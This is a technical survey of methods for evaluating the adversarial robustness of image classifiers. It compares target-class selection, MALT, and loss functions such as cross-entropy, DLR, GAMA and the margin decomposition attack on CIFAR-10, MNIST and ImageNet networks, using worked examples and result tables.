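On CIFAR-10, aiming at a different class on each restart caused Mądry's network to misclassify another 46 of 10,000 images, and the TRADES network another 63. These gains are small, but extra random restarts had almost stopped lowering accuracy. In a separate test on Mądry's network, MultiTargeted with one run per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also reports that random restarts improve the attack only marginally.

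On MNIST, by contrast, random restarts found 22 more adversarial examples than targeting did. The abstract of Gowal and colleagues' paper gives 88.36% as MultiTargeted's result on this network, but that figure, like the 44.03% for CIFAR-10, comes from the mixed attack, which also uses the ordinary margin loss. Gowal and colleagues also combined ordinary PGD, MultiTargeted and the mixed attack, counting an image as correctly classified only if all three failed on it. On every network, the combination found adversarial examples for at most three more images than the best single attack did.

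On ImageNet, targeting changed the result of a comparison between two defences. Both were versions of ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer image network, trained adversarially against randomly chosen target classes. One had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. Under random restarts with ε = 16/255, the denoising version looked more robust than the plain one, but under MultiTargeted the two looked equally robust.

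Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable wrong classes per image, the situation where random restarts did worst on the linear classifiers. They infer this from its developers' finding that it resisted attacks on random targets better than the plain network. If they are right, the extra layers put some wrong classes out of reach, but usually not all of them, and an untargeted attacker needs only one. The developers' claim about random targets is therefore compatible with the tie under MultiTargeted.

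### Where targeting loses

Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the network's nonlinearity. They first show that the theorem can fail without its assumptions, using an artificial example with a two-dimensional input, three classes and a non-convex perturbation set. In one arrangement, ordinary PGD reaches the worst allowed point from more starting points than a targeted run does. Shifting the input slightly reverses the result. A run on the margin loss can change its target partway through, which may carry it around an obstacle that would stop a run with a fixed target.

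The $\ell_\infty$ box around a real image is convex, but the set of logit vectors that the network produces from it may not be. Gowal and colleagues argue that MultiTargeted finds the best attack whenever this set is convex. That is guaranteed if the network is linear, but convexity of the set alone is not enough, because PGD adjusts the pixels, not the logits directly. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is fixed at 0. The possible logits of the wrong class then fill an interval, which is convex, but that logit can still have many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and a run can stop at a low one.

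One experiment measured how linear a trained network is, using 100 random points in the box around each of ten test images. For each logit, the gradients at these points were collected in a matrix, whose singular values show how the gradients spread over different directions. If a logit is linear, all 100 gradients are identical and only one singular value is above zero. The measure is not perfect, since gradients that point along the same line but differ in length also give a single value above zero.

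By this measure, the CIFAR-10 networks behaved more linearly than the MNIST ones, which fits the results of the attacks. Gowal and colleagues also trained two MNIST networks of their own, one the same size as Mądry's and one much smaller. The small network was the most linear of the three, and it was the only one on which targeting won with an equal number of steps:

| MNIST network | Random restarts, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
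|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Their own, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Their own, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

All runs took 1,000 steps. On the two larger networks, MultiTargeted needed nine times as many runs to roughly match random restarts. When a single logit difference has many local maxima, the attacker needs many starts for the class that matters, and dividing 180 runs among nine classes leaves only 20 for each. But the comparison involves only three networks, and the small one was also far less robust than the others, so something other than linearity may have contributed to the difference.

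### Limiting the attack to a few classes

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so even one 200-step run per class would take almost 200,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues therefore let the attacker rank the wrong classes by their logits on the original image and aim only at the top T. The other classes start with lower logits, so the attacker hopes that few of them can exceed the true class's logit within the box.

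Aiming at very few classes can be enough to beat random restarts. With 20 runs of 200 steps for each target, MultiTargeted aimed at only the top two classes (T = 2) did clearly better than 40 random restarts on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. It needed more targets on the fourth, Mądry's. On all three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested, targeting also did better with two or more target classes.

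In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked adversarially trained networks by aiming at every wrong class, then only at those with the highest predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, aiming at three classes achieved 99.13% of the full attack's success in about a third of the time, and aiming at five achieved 99.78% in just over half the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, aiming at three achieved 99.49% in 3.1% of the time. Ranking the classes by the network's predictions on an adversarial example instead of the original image helped only a little.

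The missing fraction of a per cent can matter. If the full attack fools a network on half of the test images, losing 0.87% of its successes raises the measured accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. That is nearly as much as MultiTargeted gained over random restarts on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. Three targets are probably enough for a quick check during training, but a close comparison between two defences may need more.

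Gao and colleagues compared losses using 20 PGD steps per run. Attacks with the ordinary margin loss fooled their CIFAR-10 network on 49.13% of images, and aiming at each wrong class in turn raised this to 51.36%. The gains on three other data sets were between 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the attacker makes a separate run for each class.

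They attribute the weaker results of Gowal and colleagues' version to a fixed step size, whereas their own attack halves the step when progress stalls. This explanation is doubtful. Gowal and colleagues' steps did shrink during each run, from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001, though on a preset schedule. Gowal and colleagues' top-T attack also did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they explain the MNIST result without reference to step size.

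### Ranking classes by distance

The class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank classes by an estimate of how far the image would have to move. Let ℓ be the class the network currently predicts, which for a correctly classified image is the true class. The estimated distance to class j is

$$\frac{z_\ell - z_j}{\lVert \nabla z_j - \nabla z_\ell \rVert}$$

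where the numerator is the gap between the logits and the denominator is the length of the difference between their gradients. (The paper subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which makes every score negative, but the ranking depends only on the size of the score.) Melamed and colleagues compare the numerator to a distance and the denominator to a speed, so that their ratio is like a travel time.

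Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10. Class A has a logit of 8 and a gradient difference of length 2, and class B has a logit of 5 and a gradient difference of length 10. An attacker who ranks classes by logit tries class A first, but the image must move a distance of 2/2 = 1 to reach class A and only 5/10 = 0.5 to reach class B.

For a linear classifier, the formula is exact if we measure the change by its Euclidean length. The shortest path to class j follows the gradient difference, and each unit of movement along it closes the gap by the length of that difference. However, Melamed and colleagues tested their method with $\ell_\infty$ bounds, for which the matching denominator would be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries, as in the derivation of FGSM.

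The two denominators can rank target classes differently. Suppose an image has four pixels, and two classes each have a logit gap of 4, with gradient differences (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Both gradient differences have Euclidean length 4, so the formula gives the same distance for both classes. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, however, the attacker needs ε = 1 for the first class and only ε = 0.5 for the second. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses a gradient norm matched to the type of bound to estimate the distance to a decision boundary at the start of an attack. Doing the same might improve the ranking of target classes.

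The MALT attack computes the score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and aims at the nine with the shortest estimated distances. It runs APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps on each of the nine. AutoAttack also aims at nine classes but picks those with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by aiming at the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

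Such images are rare. On five ImageNet networks, MALT's robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's, which is one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was at most seven images out of 10,000, and on one it was zero. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues compared the best of five MALT runs with AutoAttack results from a public leaderboard, which gave MALT a slight advantage. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack fooled, and it used far less computation.

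MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, and AutoAttack needs at most 9,727. When timed, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100. Ranking the classes takes 100 of MALT's passes, and aiming APGD at nine of them takes the other 1,800, however the attacker ranks them. So the saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks, and the better ranking helps make up for their absence. The ranking does not make up for a weaker attack on each class, because when Melamed and colleagues replaced APGD with a targeted version of FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, one ImageNet network's accuracy under attack was 60.64% instead of 59.84%.

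MALT computes its ranking once, at the original image, so it relies on the gradients not changing much inside the box. Melamed and colleagues tested this on one ImageNet and one CIFAR-100 network by moving from each image to the edge of the box in 100 small steps. The gradient hardly changed when they moved in a random direction. When they moved along the gradient, it also changed little at each step, but the changes added up.

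They also prove a form of near-linearity for two-layer networks, but only for directions perpendicular to the data and under strong assumptions about the data and the training. The networks in their experiments are much deeper, so the measurements are more relevant than the proof. The logits looked less linear around the image where the 52nd-ranked class succeeded than in their other examples, but the ranking still found a class that worked, so it may tolerate some curvature.

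### Recent work on choosing targets

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, study attackers who see a network's output probabilities but not its gradients. Attacks that only lower the true class's probability can drift towards one wrong class and then another without reaching any of them. Their method runs such an attack for a few iterations, then aims at the most probable wrong class for the rest of the run. On an ordinary ImageNet network, this raised the success rate of SimBA, an attack that tries small changes one at a time, from 43% to 70%.

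Success depended heavily on the choice of target. Aiming SimBA at a random wrong class lowered its success rate to 14%. In a separate test with different settings, aiming at the wrong class that ranked highest on the original image succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 80% for waiting to see which class took the lead during the attack. This result supports the top-T rule, at least for the first target.

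In another attack, by Tariolle and Yger, fixing a target brought no gain with the margin loss, and the success rate stayed at 98.7%. They explain that the margin loss already targets whichever wrong class scores highest. However, their attack uses a single target, while MultiTargeted outperforms the margin loss by also trying wrong classes with lower scores.

They found no significant benefit on two adversarially trained networks either. For most images on one of these networks, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed altogether, which left few cases of medium difficulty where a better target could help. But they used only 50 images, so each image accounted for two percentage points. A gain of half a percentage point, like the one Gowal and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, would not have shown up.

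*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing targets by meaning. It measures the similarity between class names with language models and vision-language models, then builds a fixed table of targets from the results. Using the same targets for every network makes targeted tests easier to compare. A fixed table is probably less suitable than a ranking like MALT's for finding the worst case on a particular network, because it doesn't use that network's gradients.

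Targeting also finds adversarial examples that a strong untargeted attack misses. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an untargeted attack that measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits. The paper paired this attack with 16 others, one at a time, on ten of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. APGD aimed at nine classes was the most effective addition, lowering accuracy by a further 0.52 points on one network and by 0.05 to 0.23 points on the other nine.

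The targeted partner also used more computation, since it took 100 steps for each of nine classes while the untargeted ones took 100 steps in total. Even so, in a wider test that included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the pair reduced accuracy slightly further than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, in a quarter of the time.

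## How does the choice of loss change where an attack goes?

An attacker who has not fixed a target class can still change the route of an attack by changing the loss. Write $p_i$ for the softmax probability of class i and $\nabla z_i$ for the gradient of its logit with respect to the pixels. The gradients of the two common losses are then

$$\nabla \text{CE} = (1-p_y)\left(\sum_{i \neq y} \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y\right) \qquad \nabla \text{margin} = \nabla z_{\max} - \nabla z_y$$

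where CE is the cross-entropy and $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit. The fractions $p_i/(1-p_y)$ add up to 1. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the true logit down and a weighted average of all the wrong logits up, while the margin loss pushes up only the leading one.

Suppose three wrong classes have logits of 2, 1.8 and 0. Cross-entropy gives them weights of 51%, 42% and 7%, while the margin loss gives the first class all the weight. Suppose also that the gradients of these logits with respect to one pixel are −0.1, 0.5 and 0, and that the true class's gradient is 0. The average weighted by cross-entropy is positive, so an attack on cross-entropy brightens the pixel, while an attack on the margin loss darkens it.

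### How confidence removes the gradient

The factor $1 - p_y$ in front of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With ten classes, a true-class logit of 10 and all others at 0, the factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but reduces the factor to about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

In exact arithmetic, a small factor would not harm an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where the gap between 1 and the next smaller number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The computed $p_y$ is therefore exactly 1, and $1 - p_y$ is exactly 0. The probability of each wrong class, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, is also so small that many processors replace it with zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD does not move. A random restart does not help if the network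 is just as confident at the new starting point.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits doesn't change any prediction, but this alone sharply lowered the measured accuracy.

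### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

For logits of 4, 3 and 1, with the first belonging to the true class, DLR is −1/3. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so DLR is still −1/3. Adding 5 to each logit leaves both differences the same, so DLR doesn't change then either. Adding 5 doesn't change cross-entropy, but multiplying by ten reduces it from 0.35 to about 0.00005.

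DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive only when it is wrong. Croce and Hein say that the denominator favours images where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is well below them. But an attacker can raise DLR just by lowering the third logit. In the example, lowering it from 1 to −1 raises DLR from −1/3 to −1/5, although the true class still leads the second class by 1.

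The targeted form replaces the leading wrong class with a target t and changes the denominator:

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, the loss would be −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal. With logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the third class as target, the new formula gives −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and this value can change while the ranking stays the same.

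Scale invariance is less of an advantage over the margin loss than over cross-entropy. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the margin gradient by ten and leaves its signs unchanged, so only an extreme rescaling could cause problems. Any large difference between DLR and the margin loss in an $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore probably comes from the direction that DLR's denominator adds to the gradient.

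### Comparing the three losses

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR. With APGD's self-adjusting steps, the averages were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%.

These averages combine very different results on individual CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the same fixed-step version of PGD with momentum.

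| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 54.03% | 54.16% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| Pang and colleagues | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |

Cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses on Mądry's network and useless on Pang's. DLR was 17 points stronger than the margin loss on Wang and Zhang's network and 10 points weaker on Atzmon's. Croce and Hein consider DLR more stable because the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They apparently compare the best result for each loss over all step sizes, so these limits are less reliable for someone who uses only one step size. For networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, the three losses differed only slightly.

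Cross-entropy has one advantage over DLR, in that it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the prediction has changed. This helps when the network makes random choices and may classify the same image differently next time. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such networks, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than APGD with DLR did.

### Switching losses during a run

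Since no loss is best on every network, an attacker may want to use several. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divide a run into equal stages, each with a different loss. Each later stage starts from the image the previous one reached. With 100 steps and two losses, PGD might take 50 steps on cross-entropy and then 50 on the margin loss.

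The test covered 25 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard (15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet). Every attack started from the original image and took 100 steps of size ε/4, without restarts or random noise. On all 25 networks, using cross-entropy first and then the margin loss reduced accuracy more than using either loss alone. Compared with the better single loss, the combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points more on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Using DLR instead of the margin loss in the second stage gave almost the same accuracies. Combining the margin loss with DLR brought almost no improvement, probably because the two formulas are similar.

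Part of the explanation may be that changing the loss gets a stalled search moving again. Antoniou and colleagues measured how far the image moved at each step on three networks. With a single loss, the movements shrank after a while. The step size was constant, so presumably many pixels had reached the edge of the box and clipping held them there. When the loss changed, the movements suddenly grew.

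Antoniou and colleagues also ran 50 steps on cross-entropy and 50 on the margin loss, both from the original image, and counted an attack as successful if either run fooled the network. Over the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, these separate runs lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points more than 100 steps on the better single loss did. Starting the second run from the image the first run produced lowered it by a further 0.28 points. So an attacker could get nearly three quarters of the gain from ordinary restarts with a different loss. A fixed weighted sum of the two losses did worse than the separate runs on every network.

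The order of the losses also matters, and starting with cross-entropy made a stronger attack than ending with it on all 15 networks. On a ResNet-50, for example, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss reduced accuracy to 50.29%, while the reverse order reduced it to 50.95%. Cross-entropy alone, the strongest single loss on that network, reduced it to only 52.24%.

### GAMA and its fading term

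Already in 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, had changed the loss gradually within a run. Their attack, GAMA, maximises

$$p_{\max}(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \, \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and p the list of all class probabilities. The first two terms form a margin in probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any change in the network's output, whichever class benefits. Its weight λ falls in a straight line to zero, so the attack ends on the margin alone. In the authors' code, according to Antoniou and colleagues, λ starts at 50 and reaches zero after a quarter of the steps.

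Sriramanan and colleagues explain the idea with a function of one variable, which simplifies to

$$f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x^2 - x^4$$

Gradient ascent from x = −2 stops at a low peak of height 1 at x = −1 and never reaches the peak of height 5.85 at about x = 1.37. Adding $(x+2)^2$, the squared distance from the start, removes the low peak. The ascent then continues to about x = 1.70 and moves back to the high peak at 1.37 as the added term is gradually removed.

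In an attack, the extra term weights the gradient of each class's probability by how much that probability has already changed. Suppose the true class has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70 and two wrong classes have risen from 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.10. The three gradients are then weighted in the ratio −20 : 15 : 5. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the effect to momentum, because the attack keeps pushing towards classes whose probability has already risen.

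In tests on ten CIFAR-10 defences, each attack run took 100 steps and started by shifting every pixel up or down by ε. After one run of GAMA, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.3 points lower than after one run of APGD with cross-entropy or DLR, whichever was stronger. One run of GAMA also beat five restarts of APGD with DLR on all ten defences, using a fifth of the steps. On the TRADES network, accuracy was 53.29% after one run of GAMA and 54.04% after five of APGD. Four further restarts of GAMA lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

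GAMA also works as a targeted attack. When Sriramanan and colleagues aimed it at each of the five leading wrong classes in turn, accuracy was 0.14 to 0.35 percentage points lower than with an ordinary margin loss aimed at the same classes, and lower than with any other attack in the test. A targeted version with 20 restarts of 100 steps reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.01%. Even if every restart covered all nine wrong classes, the attack would take 18,000 steps, a tenth of the number Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack used to reach 53.07%.

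The reason for GAMA's success is less certain. Sriramanan and colleagues credit the smoother loss surface, but Antoniou and colleagues point out that GAMA also changes its loss during the run, which may be enough to explain its success. They tested their own attack, which uses cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR in turn, with the same step-size schedule as GAMA. Their attack left a lower accuracy than GAMA on 11 of 15 networks, the same on two and a higher one on two. The difference was 1.10 points on one network and at most 0.2 points on the others. This shows that abrupt switching can work as well as a fading term, but it does not settle why GAMA works, and Antoniou and colleagues call for more experiments.

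### Starting with cross-entropy and continuing with DLR

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) presents a simpler combination. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop. Variant A in the paper computes this gradient from cross-entropy and uses DLR from then on. In the algorithm as described, cross-entropy therefore determines only the first step. That step can still matter because APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which can move a pixel from anywhere in its range to the edge.

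Variant A lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points more than APGD with DLR alone on all twelve networks tested, and took practically the same time. Eight of the networks were attacked with a single run of 100 steps and the other four with five restarts. Using DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards was weaker than DLR alone on all eight networks where it was tried.

A second version, Variant A+, starts with a few steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class. Once the class in tenth place mostly stops changing from one step to the next, the attack switches to ordinary DLR. The paper does not explain why moving away from that class should help, but the extra steps lowered accuracy slightly further on every network.

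Targeted APGD makes a separate run for each target class. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds, while Variant A+ reduced it to 67.44% in 275 seconds. Their results were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on eleven of the twelve networks. On the twelfth, which classifies photographs of house numbers, targeted APGD was 0.7 points stronger.

### Measuring the margin in probabilities

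The first two terms of GAMA's loss, $p_{\max} - p_y$, reappear as the loss of Xie and colleagues' probability-margin attack. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla(p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y \, \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \, \nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term on the right is the gradient of cross-entropy, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. The ordinary margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights. With the probability margin, the weights are $p_y$ and $p_{\max}$, which change during the attack. If $p_y$ is 0.90 and $p_{\max}$ is 0.05, the cross-entropy term has 18 times as much weight as the other. When the two probabilities are equal, the direction is the same as for the ordinary margin loss. A run on this loss therefore changes gradually from cross-entropy to the margin loss,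 the order that worked best for Antoniou and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 leading networks from RobustBench. With 100 steps of PGD, this loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss did on every network. Compared with the best of those three, it lowered accuracy by a further 0.03 to 0.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.15 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.59 to 1.56 on ImageNet.

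Like cross-entropy, the probability margin can have a vanishing gradient on a very confident network, because $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other weights are close to 0. These 29 networks were all adversarially trained, so the results provide little evidence about networks like Atzmon's, where an attacker would probably have to rescale the logits first.

The full attack runs for 100 steps in two stages. For the first 25 steps it uses only one term of the loss, either $p_{\max}$ or $-p_y$, switching terms at each restart. For the other 75 steps it uses both terms. The step size falls from 2ε to zero within each stage. Xie and colleagues took this design from the margin decomposition attack, which splits the ordinary margin loss in the same way.

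As written, the algorithm begins its first run with $-p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y$, so the two gradients have the same signs. A single run therefore begins, in effect, with 25 steps on cross-entropy. The full attack reduced accuracy more than every other individual attack in the comparison on all 29 networks, though never by more than 0.2 points.

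### One best loss or a mixture?

Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked four of the same networks as Xie and colleagues. Both groups used 100 steps and one run per image. Their results for APGD with DLR agree to within 0.1 points, so their other figures should be comparable too. "Small" and "large" are two sizes of the same type of network.

| Network | DLR alone | Probability margin alone | Alternating losses | Variant A+ | Probability-margin attack |
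|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 68.23% | 68.10% | 67.46% | 67.44% | 67.33% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 71.61% | 71.34% | 70.87% | 70.74% | 70.67% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 39.59% | 39.47% | 39.07% | 38.94% | 38.92% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 43.92% | 43.66% | 43.00% | 42.88% | 42.83% |

All three attacks that combine losses did better than both single losses. In Xie and colleagues' wider test, alternating losses beat the probability margin alone on 28 of 29 networks. The evidence therefore favours combining losses, provided they differ enough and cross-entropy comes first.

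The best mixture is harder to identify. The probability-margin attack beats alternating losses by 0.13 to 0.20 points in the table, but it also uses a better step-size schedule. When Antoniou and colleagues replaced their constant step with the schedule of the margin decomposition attack, the accuracies they measured on 15 CIFAR-10 networks fell by an average of 0.15 points. The schedule alone could therefore account for most of the lead.

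Xie and colleagues also tested a single loss that came close to the mixtures. Yu and Xu designed it to limit floating-point errors, the source of the vanishing gradients described above. With plain PGD, it was within 0.2 points of alternating losses on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception was an ImageNet defence that combines several classifiers, where it left 62.53% accuracy and alternating losses left 59.29%. The strongest practical reason to use more than one loss is that an evaluator cannot easily know in advance which network will be the exception.

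## Why can a hundred random restarts miss what a change of loss finds?

On some networks, the usual losses lead PGD away from adversarial examples from almost every starting point. One example is a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation (Adv-Interp), a variant of adversarial training that also alters the training labels. After 100 random restarts of 400 steps each, the network still classified about 71% of images correctly. An attack that split the margin loss into its two terms reduced accuracy to 45% with only 100 steps per run.

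*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) attributes such gaps to a conflict between the two terms. The journal version (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends the tests from 17 defences to 24 and changes some of the figures.

### When the larger gradient points the wrong way

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$, which raises the logit of the leading wrong class, and $\nabla(-z_y)$, which lowers that of the true class. If the two terms have the same sign at a pixel, one step does both. If their signs differ, the larger term determines the sign of the sum. PGD uses only that sign, so the smaller term has no effect on how the pixel changes. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term outweighs the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

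They illustrate the problem with a sketch of a two-class classifier whose input is a single number. The following logits behave similarly. Let δ be the attacker's change, anywhere from −2 to 2, and let class 1 be the true class:

$$z_1 = 2 - \delta \qquad\qquad z_2 = 1 - 0.5\,\delta - 0.5\,\delta^3$$

At δ = 0 the classifier is correct, with logits of 2 and 1. The gradient of $-z_1$ is +1 and that of $z_2$ is −0.5, so the gradient of the margin $z_2 - z_1$ is +0.5 and PGD increases δ. The margin rises from −1 to about −0.81 at δ = 0.58 and falls after that, so the run stops there without causing a misclassification.

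The adversarial examples are at the other end, below about δ = −1.52. At δ = −2 the true class's logit has doubled to 4, but the wrong class's logit has risen from 1 to 6. An attacker who only tries to increase $z_2$ gets there from any starting point, because $z_2$ always rises as δ decreases. An attacker who only tries to decrease $z_1$ ends at δ = 2, where the margin is −4.

### Why the logits have to curve

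A large difference between the two gradients does not by itself make PGD fail. Without the cubic term, both logits in the example are linear and the margin is −1 + 0.5δ. One gradient is still twice the size of the other, but the margin is now highest at the right end, where PGD goes. In any linear two-class model, the combined gradient is the same everywhere, and following it leads to the highest margin in the box.

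The attack fails in the curved version because the slope of $z_2$ steepens from −0.5 at δ = 0 to −6.5 at δ = −2, and the gradient at the starting point gives no hint of this. So the imbalance determines which way the attack sets off, but curvature makes that the wrong way. (With three or more classes, the margin loss can mislead an attack even if every logit is linear, but the cause is then the choice of class.)

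Random restarts would soon solve the one-number example. Starts below −0.58 make up 36% of the interval and all lead left, so five restarts succeed 89% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 image, however, a random start hardly changes the logits, so a term that dominates at the original image probably also dominates at nearly every random start. Ma and colleagues likewise suggest that the imbalance can extend over wide regions of the box.

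### The gradient imbalance ratio

To measure the conflict, Ma and colleagues consider only the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs. They divide these pixels into a group $s_1$, where the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger, and a group $s_2$, where the gradient of $-z_y$ is larger. For each group they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, which gives $r_1$ and $r_2$. The gradient imbalance ratio, or GIR, is the larger total divided by the smaller:

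$$\text{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Suppose an image has four pixels with these gradients:

| Pixel | Gradient of $z_{\max}$ | Gradient of $-z_y$ | Sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | none, since the signs agree |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $s_2$ |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | $s_1$ |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | $s_2$ |

Then $r_1$ is 0.4, $r_2$ is 1.2 and the ratio is 3.

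The ratio does not show which term dominates, and it can be high even when only a few pixels conflict. A linear two-class model could have these gradients and a ratio of 3, yet PGD would find the best attack on it. The ratio also describes only one point, usually the original image, and changes as an attack moves.

Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was much higher for some defences than for an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. But it was a poor guide to robustness. MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently, had a higher ratio than a defence called Sense, but its robustness was more than 11 points higher under the study's strongest single attack. Ma and colleagues warn that the ratio cannot predict how far an evaluation overstates a network's robustness.

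A more direct check is to attack with each term separately. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD, each of size ε/4, with cross-entropy, the full margin loss, $z_{\max}$ alone and $-z_y$ alone. On the network with standard adversarial training, each term alone gave a weaker attack than the full margin loss. On four other defences, raising $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the network on more images than the full margin loss did. The step size and number of steps were the same throughout, so the loss must account for the difference.

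On those four defences, cross-entropy did about as well as $-z_y$ alone. Cross-entropy also lowers the true class's logit, so switching to it from the margin loss does not remove the $-z_y$ term that causes the problem. For one image on the Adv-Interp network, moving the pixels in the direction that lowers the true class's logit left the margin flat, but moving them in the opposite direction raised it steeply. As in the one-number example, the attack could succeed by raising the true class's score.

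### The margin decomposition attack

The margin decomposition attack, or MD, uses the separate terms at the beginning of each run and the full margin afterwards. With Ma and colleagues' settings, a run has 100 steps:

1. Draw a uniformly random starting point in the box.
2. For the first 20 steps, climb one term alone. Use $-z_y$ on odd-numbered runs and $z_{\max}$ on even-numbered ones.
3. For the other 80 steps, climb the full margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$.
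4. Keep the image with the highest loss found in any run.

In the one-number example, a run that begins with $z_2$ reaches δ = −2. The gradient of the full margin also points left there, so the second stage keeps the adversarial example. A run that begins with $-z_1$ reaches δ = 2, and the gradient of the full margin then moves it back left. With small steps, it would stop at δ = 0.58 and fail. The attack alternates between the two terms because the attacker does not know in advance which one dominates. An evaluator who made only one run would never try $z_{\max}$ alone.

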